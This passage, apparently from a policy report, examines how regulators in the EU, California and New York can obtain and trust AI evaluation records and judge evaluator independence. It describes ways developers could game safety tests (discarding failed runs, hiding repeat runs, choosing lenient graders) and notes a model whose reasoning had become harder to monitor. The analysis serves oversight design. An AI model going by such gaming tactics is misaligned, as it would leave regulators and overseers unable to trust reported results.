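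Under that rule, the Commission can demand the transcripts and ask how many attempts the model had on each network, but it cannot ask a company whether it accepts that its elicitation fell short of the state of the art. Questions about motive are harder. In *Orkem*, the court struck out some questions about the purpose of the company's actions because the answers could have amounted to confessions. This is less of a problem with signatories to the Code, who agree to record, before any investigation begins, their reasons for considering a risk acceptable. The Commission can then demand the existing documents that contain those reasons.

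A recital of the Act, reproduced on the Mishcon de Reya website, gives AI developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. These include the reasons for any decision against them and, except in urgent cases, at least ten working days to respond before the authority makes it. They do not include a right to silence.

In the United States, companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, but they do have some protection against unchecked inspection. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that punished hotel owners who refused to show their guest registers to the police on the spot. The Court held that owners must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before complying. The owners had not challenged the duty to keep the registers, which suggests that a rule that only requires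 companies to keep test logs would be the easiest kind of record rule to defend.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to make people and companies speak, and a mandatory report is a form of speech. Courts are fairly tolerant of such requirements when the speech is commercial. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. Outside that category, a law that dictates the content of speech usually must pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

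*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a transparency law can fail in court. California required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and it planned to publish the reports. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the reports went beyond commercial speech because they made companies state positions on contested political subjects. It found that this part of the law probably failed strict scrutiny, and California later agreed not to enforce it.

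An AI developer could argue that having to report on "catastrophic risk" also forces it to take a position on a contested subject. The argument is weaker for a test result, because a detail such as the number of attempts per network is a fact about how the company tested its product. A statement that the model poses an unacceptable danger is closer to an opinion. SB 53 reduces the problem by letting developers set their own thresholds and describe their own methods, which makes the law easier to defend in court but the resulting reports harder to compare.

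The First Amendment still applies when a record goes confidentially to the government. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also from 2024, the same appeals court considered a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request. Although the law kept the assessments from the public, the court applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably failed. The court objected that the law made businesses judge the risk from speech that the state disfavoured. It added that a duty to measure other risks of a service and report them to the government might be permissible.

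On that reasoning, a mandatory report on whether a model can break into hospital networks looks fairly safe. A report on whether the model spreads extremist views or manipulates voters is closer to the laws that failed, even if the developer uses the same harness and grader for both.

Courts have only begun to apply these cases to AI. In December 2025 xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal district judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling is only modest support for SB 53, because it was an early decision by a single trial judge and concerned training data rather than evaluations. By contrast, the executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel AI disclosures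 in violation of the First Amendment.

### Tests that nobody ran

Article 91 covers documentation and information, and does not mention creating new evidence by experiment. Suppose the AI Office reads in the Model Report that the developer gave the model one attempt per network, and wants the score for ten attempts per network, which the developer has never tested. A request for 400 new runs would be difficult to base on Article 91. The office could probably ask the developer to count how many existing runs hit the limit of 200 commands, because the logs already record this.

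The office has other ways to address the missing test. It can ask whether the developer considered ten attempts and, within the *Orkem* limits, why it chose one. If the answer shows that the testing fell short of the state of the art, the developer may have broken its duty under Article 55 to evaluate the model properly, and the Commission can seek corrective measures or a fine. The office can also run its own tests on the model. Given these possibilities, a developer may well decide that 400 runs would cost less, particularly if the office raises the matter in the informal talks that the Commission prefers.

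Signatories have less room to refuse a new test. They have promised to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant criminals, and a gang that wants to break into a hospital would not stop after one attempt. They have also promised to update their assessments as test methods improve. A signatory could therefore have to run a new test for the AI Office within months, even if Article 91 gives the office no power to order one.

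California's attorney general has a narrower basis for complaint. If a developer promises ten attempts per network in its published framework but makes only one, it has violated the framework and can face a penalty. If the developer promises only one attempt or doesn't specify a number, SB 53 gives the state no clear way to demand ten.

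## What evaluation records can and cannot reveal

Suppose the AI Office obtains a complete and accurate log of the hospital hacking test, with every command, setting and score. An official could learn a lot from it without using the model, such as how far the model had got each time the harness stopped it. But the log can't show how an attempt that nobody made would have turned out, or reveal a danger that nobody tested for.

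Other faults do leave evidence in the log, but none in the scores that most people read.

### Faults that the scores hide

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found several such faults in their own software. They were running a common check on whether a benchmark measures what it should, in which researchers edit the test items slightly and see how the score changes. Edits that change only the form, such as the style of the answer labels, should barely affect the score, while edits that reverse the meaning of a question usually should affect it. They ran the check on five publicly available safety benchmarks with two small open models, Qwen and Mistral, using 200 items for each of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

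One of the edits, which relabelled the answers, never reached the models on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ. The software stored the new label style where the scoring code didn't read it, so the edit left every item unchanged. Anyone who saw only the results would have concluded that relabelling the answers had no effect on the models. A check on an older part of the software was reassuring because it found only 0.2% and 1.8% of items unchanged.

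Another fault was in reading Qwen's free-text answers to TruthfulQA, from which a pattern-matching program (a parser) picked out the model's choices. The parser could read only 44% of the answers, and the software marked the rest as wrong. Edits that changed Qwen's writing style also changed how many answers the parser could read, so part of the model's apparent sensitivity to formatting came from the parser.

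A third group of faults came from scoring benchmarks in ways their makers did not intend. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The software treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so Mistral's 99% meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype, although the score looked like excellent fairness. On TruthfulQA, the software listed the correct answers first, and Qwen got a perfect score in an early run. The team introduced the last fault of this kind while repairing the relabelling edit. The new scoring code checked only the 50 most likely next words, which usually included neither permitted answer, so it returned the same default answer whatever the edit.

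The fourth fault made the margins of error unreliable. The software resampled the original and edited items separately, when it should have compared each item with its own edited version. The evidence for this fault is weaker because it comes from a model that the team had dropped from the study.

Qwen's answers on BBQ, a bias benchmark, did not change when the researchers swapped one demographic group for another. A fair model's answers should stay the same after this swap, although on most benchmarks a score that stays the same when the meaning changes suggests a broken test. Qwen was also right only 34% of the time on questions with three options, which is close to guessing. A guessing model's answers may not change either, so this result alone does not show that Qwen is fair.

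A complete record would help an official detect some of these faults more than others. With the exact prompts, the official could find the empty edit in minutes by comparing the text before and after it. The unreadable answers would show up in almost any sample of transcripts. The official would need to know how CrowS-Pairs is supposed to work to catch the inverted fairness score, and could not tell from any log whether Qwen was fair or merely guessing.

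Li and colleagues turned these lessons into a check with six points:

- The edits reach the model, and any parser can read at least 95% of the answers.
- The unedited score is clearly better than guessing.
- Changes of form move the score enough to serve as a basis for comparison.
- The error bars pair each item with its edited version.
- The report states whether a change of meaning should move the score.
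- Every repair comes with a test for the bug and an inspection of the new output.

None of the ten combinations qualified as confirmatory, the highest grade. Three were ineligible, three relied on scoring that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical check, and two were exploratory. This is partly because the last two of the six points existed only as proposals, so no combination could have passed all six, however good the data. The study covers only two small models and one team's code, so it cannot show how common such faults are elsewhere. It does show that broken software can produce plausible, publishable numbers, and that repairing the software can break it again.

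The team wants anyone who produces evaluation evidence for regulators to publish a history of the bugs they found. Each entry would give the wrong number as a reader would have seen it and how much the fix changed it. Officials could then see how hard the developer had looked for bugs. But careful teams would look worse than careless ones because they would list more bugs, and if a regulator treated a long list as a bad sign, developers would soon report fewer.

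### Proposals for better records

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test. Its template covers who the evaluators were, how they were chosen and paid, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators would also state their assumptions, limitations and reasons for their choices. Of 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, only 7 specified the evaluators' access or resources, and 3 gave any details of selection, contracts or conflicts of interest. None stated what would make the result out of date, such as further training of the model.

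These counts measure openness rather than quality, so a report that admitted it had no outside review and explained why got full marks for that item. Staufer and colleagues also concede that readers would have trouble verifying what evaluators disclose.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects published results and flags missing information, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For tests of AI agents, the plan and the limits of the run were always missing. The cap of 200 commands in the hospital test is one such limit.

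The system also shows that people rarely check published scores, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences are probably random variation, which the threshold doesn't account for, and some of the blanks may be details that a developer published in a form the software didn't collect. A fully completed form also scores well on the completeness measure even if the test was poor.

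In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) propose publishing evaluation procedures but keeping live test items confidential. Evaluators could disclose who wrote the items, how difficult the items are, how they checked for leaks and when they last updated the test, all without giving away the answers. Esposito and Zhang support this with a mathematical model in which publishing items lowers a benchmark's validity and publishing procedures raises it. Because they assume both effects, the model clarifies their argument but doesn't prove it.

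A description of the evaluation procedure without the test items would not have revealed the bugs in *Auditing the Audit*. The team believed it had changed the answer labels, so it would have honestly reported doing so. Only someone who saw the prompts could have known that the labels had not changed. This is a reason to let a few outsiders inspect the items in confidence, which can be done without adding the items to anyone's training data.

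Even a record that includes every prompt may present a choice as a technical detail. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks in capability tests, and OpenAI chose to count these refusals as successes because it preferred overstating the danger to missing it.

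In the hospital test, suppose the model breaks into 14 networks, fails on 16 and refuses to attack 10. If refusals count as failures, it scores 14 out of 40, below the threshold of 20. If they count as successes, it scores 24 and exceeds the threshold. If the developer leaves them out, it scores 14 out of 30, or 47%, just under the equivalent threshold of 50%. OpenAI's rule of counting refusals as successes is the most cautious of the three, but it makes models harder to compare. A later model with the same skill that refused only twice would score about 20 and look less dangerous.

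Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public taxonomy of the points at which developers make such judgement calls. Developers would have to state their choice at each point and the principle behind it, but the Office would not dictate the choice. The Office could then see which companies were outliers and ask them why. Another of her examples is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. Better tests could measure this decline more precisely, but someone would still have to decide how much of it is acceptable.

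The taxonomy would make it harder to pass off a value judgement as a method. But officials can list only the choices they know about, and a developer that never considered phishing has no decision about it to disclose.

### One test, two records

None of these proposals was designed mainly to show whether two evaluators share an instrument. A record that did so could be quite short. Take the earlier test in which a model deletes patient records by mistake and a manager asks what happened. A developer and an external evaluator have both run it, and each has filled in the same form. (All the entries are invented.)

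| Field | Developer | External evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what wrote the items | Staff wrote 20 seeds; Model A turned them into 4,000 conversations | Staff wrote 20 new seeds; Model A turned them into 4,000 conversations |
| Grader | Model A, with the developer's marking guide | Model B, with the developer's marking guide |
| Runs during training | 31 | None |
| Discarded runs | 3: two server crashes, one "faulty set-up" | None |
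| Raw transcripts | All kept | All kept |
| Grader error against human labels | People confirmed all 80 lies the grader found, and found no others in 200 of the 3,920 passed transcripts | Not measured |
| Conversations with a lie | 2.0% | 2.2% |

An official who saw only the last row would probably conclude that two organisations had confirmed each other's finding. The first row weakens that conclusion, because Model A played the hospital both times. The official could ask the evaluator to repeat part of the test with a different auditor model. A developer could disguise the overlap by having staff lightly edit Model A's drafts and sign them as authors, so the form should come with the original drafts.

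The items may also have flaws that a list of their authors would not reveal. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking test. In the evaluation discussed here, a dummy that never replied to the manager would get a perfect score because it would never lie. Evaluators could add the dummy's score to the record with almost no extra work.

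The link in the second row is less obvious. The evaluator chose a different grader but kept the developer's marking guide. Changing the grader helps only somewhat, because graders from different companies still share many errors. If the guide classifies "the records are temporarily unavailable" as tactful rather than as a lie, both graders will probably accept it. Either organisation could also try several graders and name only the most lenient, unless it has to commit to one before seeing any scores.

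An official can use the 31 runs during training to estimate how much the developer could have learned from the test before the final run. A developer could easily understate the number of runs by using a near copy of the test under another name and reporting only one use of the official version. Automatic logs of computing use would make this harder to hide, but an official would still have to judge which tests count as copies.

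Developers have good reasons to discard a run when a server crashes, but "faulty set-up" is vague enough to also cover runs discarded because the model failed. If the model's true rate of lying is right at the developer's limit, so that each run has an even chance of passing, a developer who can discard failures at will has a 1 − 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 94%, chance of getting at least one pass in four runs. The harness could number every run before it starts and send the number to an outsider, so that the developer would have to explain any gap in the sequence.

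With enough transcripts, an official can check most of the other entries. If the model lies in 2% of conversations, the five random samples that the EU's Code requires have about a one-in-ten chance of including a lie. But one person would need months to read 4,000 transcripts, so the official, rather than the developer, should choose a sample to read. To make later edits detectable, the developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of the files straight after the run. This is a short code that no longer matches the files if anyone changes a character. It would not expose a run that the developer had rigged from the start.

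The figures on grader error leave room for many missed lies. Even if a check of 200 passed transcripts finds no lies, up to about 1.5% of all passed transcripts could still contain them, at 95% confidence. That would be nearly 60 lies among 3,920 passed transcripts, in addition to the 80 the grader found, so the true rate of lying could be about 3.5%. The developer could also make its grader look better by picking easy transcripts for the check, or by showing people the grader's verdict before they gave their own.

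Caban recommends reporting grader error with a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. The grader in the earlier example agreed with experts 95% of the time, but it flagged 62 of 1,000 transcripts while the experts flagged 20. Two graders who flagged transcripts at random at those rates would agree 92.05% of the time, so the corrected figure is (0.95 − 0.9205)/(1 − 0.9205), or about 0.37. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a closely related measure when a score decides a release or goes to a regulator. In a survey of 55 hand-picked papers on evaluating agents, 26 gave no chance-corrected statistic.

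### Reports drafted by AI

AI models can now fill in evaluation forms. Reuel and colleagues already use a language model to write the benchmark descriptions in their system, followed by a check for factual consistency. Developers may well do the same with the reports they must submit to regulators, especially when they release new models every few weeks.

Once models draft these forms, a well-filled form will be weaker evidence that anyone thought about the answers. A model can write a fluent justification for one attempt per network as easily as for ten, even after the results are in. The riskiest period may be when the drafts are good but not quite reliable, because staff rewrite obviously bad drafts but may send the AI Office one that reads well without checking it for errors.

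If Model A writes the items, grades the answers and drafts the report, its limitations section will probably omit whatever Model A overlooked when writing the items. The record should therefore name the model that drafted each part.

On the other hand, AI makes long records more useful to the people who receive them. A model can read all 4,000 transcripts and compare every figure in a report with the logs. An AI tool has already helped the American testing centre find the false successes in CVE-Bench. An official who doesn't want to rely on another model can trace a random sample of statements back to the logs by hand, though this will only find false statements, not omissions. If 5% of the statements are wrong, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

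### What happened in New York City

New York City has required employers to publish AI test results on a large scale. Its Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary online and notify applicants. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law.

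The audit compares how often different groups advance. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum and only requires employers to publish the ratio.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that five months after enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 began, 155 student investigators searched for the documents it requires from 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, but could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. This uncertainty is termed "null compliance" in the paper. It arises because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. Two employers with identical software can reach different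 answers, depending on how much weight they give its scores.

Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. The paper puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more. Nearly all the audits that employers posted reported ratios above 0.8. That may mean the software was mostly fair, or that employers with worse figures decided the law didn't apply to them.

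State auditors later confirmed that the city was missing violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller's office examined enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". In a review of 32 companies, the city had found one problem and the state's auditors found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. The city has promised to improve, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

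The audits that did appear were hard to use. The city keeps no central archive, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 of them for *Auditing the Audits*. Some employers and auditors replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers saved a proper copy.

Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can change the result. Suppose that in the example above another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and none of them advanced. An audit that left them out would give a ratio of 0.8, but if all 20 were women, the true ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

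Some of these problems are less serious for advanced AI models. The AI Office deals with a few dozen well-known developers and receives their reports directly, so it will usually notice if one doesn't arrive. But developers still have discretion over what the reports contain. Under the EU's Code, they are the first to decide which results are relevant to a risk, and in California they set their own thresholds. A regulator could therefore receive every report on time and still see mostly the favourable tests. The simplest fixes from New York are a central archive that keeps old versions and a duty to explain in writing why a rule doesn't apply.

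Better archives would not have changed what the New York audits measured. The law covers sex and race but not age or disability, and Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes this narrow focus partly to industry lobbying. Even a complete and honest set of audits will not reveal that a program rejects most applicants over 50, because nobody has compared the age groups. The two hospital records have the same limitation. An official can learn from them that Model A wrote both sets of conversations, which is a good reason to give the second result less weight, but someone has to write and run a different test to find out what Model A left out.

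## Who chooses, pays and vets the evaluator

The developer usually chooses who designs and runs that different test. In early December 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised the White House that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor hired on time could have no standard to audit against for the first month.

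The promises add dates to an accord from September. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments but doesn't define who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do assessments. Still, without a definition, a company could keep its promise by having the firm that helped design its safety controls audit them.

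### Money, judgement and instruments

"Independent" can mean at least three things. Financial independence means the developer doesn't own, manage or fund the evaluator. Editorial independence means the evaluator decides what to test, how to interpret the results and what to publish. Instrument independence means the evaluator's instrument differs enough from the developer's that the two rarely produce the same errors.

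An evaluator can have one of these without the others. Suppose a university team takes no money from the developer in the hospital example and can publish whatever it likes. It downloads the developer's 40 practice networks, gives the model one attempt at each, and honestly reports a score of about 4. A consultancy paid by the developer writes its own test of phishing emails and finds that the model is very good at them. Everyone else missed this danger, but the consultancy's contract may let the developer keep the finding private.

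Most rules focus on money and management. This is understandable, because an official can check who owns a company by reading documents, but it takes an experiment to find out whether two tests miss the same problems.

### Scoring evaluators in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice expects developers of the most advanced models to use independent external evaluators or justify not using them, so the AI Office needs a way to tell who qualifies. On 15 July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, and on 21 October it published a report on the meeting. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and their independence. A qualified evaluator has expertise in the relevant field and the skills to evaluate models for systemic risks.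 An independent one is free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts suggested clarifying the scoring, including the criteria for financial and managerial independence, and the office says its views may change as the field develops.

Scores allow finer distinctions than a pass or fail, but if the office simply added the two scores, a highly skilled firm with close ties to the developer could outrank a competent firm with none. A minimum score on each would prevent that.

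In this description, "operational influence" comes closest to instrument independence. A developer that supplies the evaluator's harness, grader and default settings arguably has such influence. An evaluator that chooses the same public tools itself is free of the developer's influence but may still share the developer's blind spots.

These criteria apply to evaluators that developers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excludes the independent experts the Commission can appoint to test a model on its behalf. The Commission's draft implementing regulation of March 2026 covers those experts and sets out the Commission's powers of access to models.

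### How far back to look

The criteria for an expert's independence in Article 3 of the March draft cover shared ownership, governance, management, personnel and resources, as well as contractual relationships, over the preceding 12 months. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) sets out the objections of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

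One objection is that the criteria miss important ties, such as research funding, free computing power and seats on advisory boards. Another is that the Commission only has to take the criteria into account, so a conflict of interest wouldn't automatically exclude anyone. The draft also doesn't require experts to declare their conflicts, although the Commission's rules for its own scientific panel on AI do.

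The institute compares the draft with the rules at two older EU agencies, which look further back:

| Rules | Period before appointment | Ties covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's March draft | 12 months | Ownership, management, staff, resources and contracts | Commission takes them into account |
| European Medicines Agency | 3 years | Employment, consultancy and advisory roles in the drug industry | Restrictions on the expert's role |
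| European Food Safety Authority | 5 years | Investments, jobs, consultancy, research funding and other interests | Expert must declare them |
| Future of Life Institute's proposal, from August 2028 | 12 months | Any tie to any developer that creates a conflict | Automatic exclusion |
| The same proposal | 12 to 36 months | Ties to the developer whose model is under test | Commission takes them into account |

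Suppose an engineer left OpenAI 20 months ago and the Commission wants her to test an OpenAI model. The draft's 12-month period would not cover her old job. Under the institute's later rules, the Commission would take that job into account but could still appoint her. If she had left eight months ago, those rules would bar her from testing any developer's model, including Google's.

Until 2 August 2028, however, the institute would let experts move straight from a developer into evaluation if they cut all current ties. It argues that there are too few qualified people for stricter rules. But the loosest rules would then apply while the Commission handles its first cases, which may shape how it handles later ones.

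The institute would also bar experts from working for a developer for 12 months after an appointment, with no exception for the early years. This addresses a risk that a check on past jobs can't detect, which is that an expert may try to please a company they hope to join.

None of these periods is very relevant to instruments. The draft's reference to shared "resources" might cover a private harness that the developer lends to the expert. It would be harder to apply to a public harness, because most of the field would then count as sharing resources.

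### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum.

AEF-1 gives more attention to editorial independence than the European criteria do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises AEF-1's conditions. Evaluators need at least open-ended use of the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. An evaluator with all of these could have asked for ten attempts per network in the hospital test. The standard lets evaluators build a different instrument, but they can still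 choose the developer's.

AEF-1 forbids the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these provisions leave large gaps. The checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not those who recently left such a job or have an offer of one.

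While METR was assessing Anthropic, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with the company, yet the form correctly recorded that no evaluator worked there. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so the information was public. A less open evaluator could have filled in the same form without disclosing the job discussions.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop one developer from controlling the evaluator that tests its rival. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced in November 2026 as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't disqualify Goodfire as an evaluator. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

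*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), an earlier post by the same critic, extends the complaint to the forum's members, arguing that many of them depend on charities linked to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and share staff and board members with one another and with the industry. Charity funding doesn't give a developer control over a report, but groups that hire from the same circle and apply to the same funders may well worry about the same dangers and so have similar threat models.

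In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum tightened its conditions for evaluators with employee-like access to a company. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that developers own or govern, that do other significant business with developers, or whose payment depends on the findings. It also calls on companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. This last condition comes closest to instrument independence, because a disagreement between two evaluators is often the first sign of a fault in one of their tests.

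### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how far the auditor relied on the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which matches current best practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company's practices as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They don't consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet.

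In the hospital example, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the log of the 40 runs as complete, while an auditor at a higher level could compare it with records of computing use and find a dozen runs missing. Under the proposal, auditors would address gaps in the test itself, such as phishing, by defining their own metrics and criteria instead of checking the ones the company chose.

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules on money than those in AEF-1. They want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

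Developers have been more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, treats outside assessment as a complement to developers' internal testing. Under this approach, developers would probably choose the evaluator and set the scope of the work.

### Who controls the computers

Even an evaluator with full formal freedom needs computers, access to the model and money to operate. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, which is control over what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test depends on.

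One study searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025 and found 12 that met its criteria. Three researchers classified each project separately and then settled their differences. The study counted a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, because the evaluator controls the resources for the funded period, but counted free credits from a technology company as only partial control.

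Three benchmark projects (Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench) had African-led designs but depended on outside infrastructure, and all three reached only partial independence. The Uhura team, for instance, tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI. A fourth project, by the South African company Lelapa AI, partly controlled its infrastructure and also reached partial independence. Only two projects had authority over both design and infrastructure, and only those two reached high independence.

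Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result partly follows from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also describe it as a pattern in a few cases, not a statistical finding. The two highly independent projects show that the necessary control need not be expensive. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, needed about 20 hours of processor time for its main study, and the South African SAfriSenti team used university hardware and cloud services with no outside funding. But neither project tested a leading developer's unreleased model. The developer controls access to such a model, regardless of how much computing power the evaluator has.

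The second part of the study covers three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. In each test, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. For the July 2025 test, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. A lead institute ran those tasks, and the lead institutes' tools scored the results. Automated scoring in that test was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the language Kenya had contributed.

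Kenya supplied a new threat and new test items but used the same grader as everyone else. Adan and colleagues call control over the test material content authority, and distinguish it from authority over the framework, which includes the metrics and scorers. A regulator that considered only who wrote the tasks would overestimate how independent the result was.

Wealth doesn't fully explain the division, since Canada also has no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises. The records don't show whether it wanted one. In the July exercise, the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed, the reverse of Kenya's role.

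### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a study of factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Certain polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

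The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. They randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

- The regulator's project assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, set in advance.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges returned to a random 20% of the sites to repeat the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
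- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

The researchers also had measurements repeated at factories under the old system to check those auditors' honesty. The auditors had reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they invented numbers low enough to pass and high enough to look plausible.

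Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest people. The factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the sites that had polluted the most.

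Because the changes came as a package, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Simple arithmetic suggests that the back-checks could deter cheating even though they covered only a fifth of the sites. If each false reading independently has a one-in-five chance of being remeasured, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) of having at least one rechecked.

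### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU has since chosen a system closer to Gujarat's old one. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense, and each platform picks its auditor. Article 37 tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to what is being audited in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

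In late 2024, platforms published the first round of audit reports, most of them written by large accountancy firms. Some auditors gave negative conclusions on particular duties, so client payment did not make every audit a formality. But readers can't tell how many violations the auditors missed, because the Act doesn't provide for random back-checks. In Gujarat, a reported violation rate of 7% could also have seemed reassuring before anyone repeated the measurements.

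The Act's audits also show how a financially independent auditor can end up using its client's benchmarks. The Commission's detailed audit rules require the platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. This does little harm when the duty is precise, such as publishing a report by a certain date. But platforms must also take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. An auditor with no accepted way to judge effectiveness may well start from the platform's benchmarks, and ten-year limits and bans on consultancy will not change that.

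### Which parts would work for AI

Random assignment and central payment could carry over to AI fairly directly. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, and the AI Office could assign evaluators from a list of qualified ones. Because developers would no longer choose their evaluators, evaluators would also have less reason to fear losing access to the next model after a critical report, a pressure that Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address.

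Back-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, the auditors had a sound way to measure emissions but lied about the results. A technician could check their reports by drawing gas from the same chimney, weighing the dust on a filter and comparing the result with a legal limit. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little, but large and consistent differences across many factories are hard to explain innocently.

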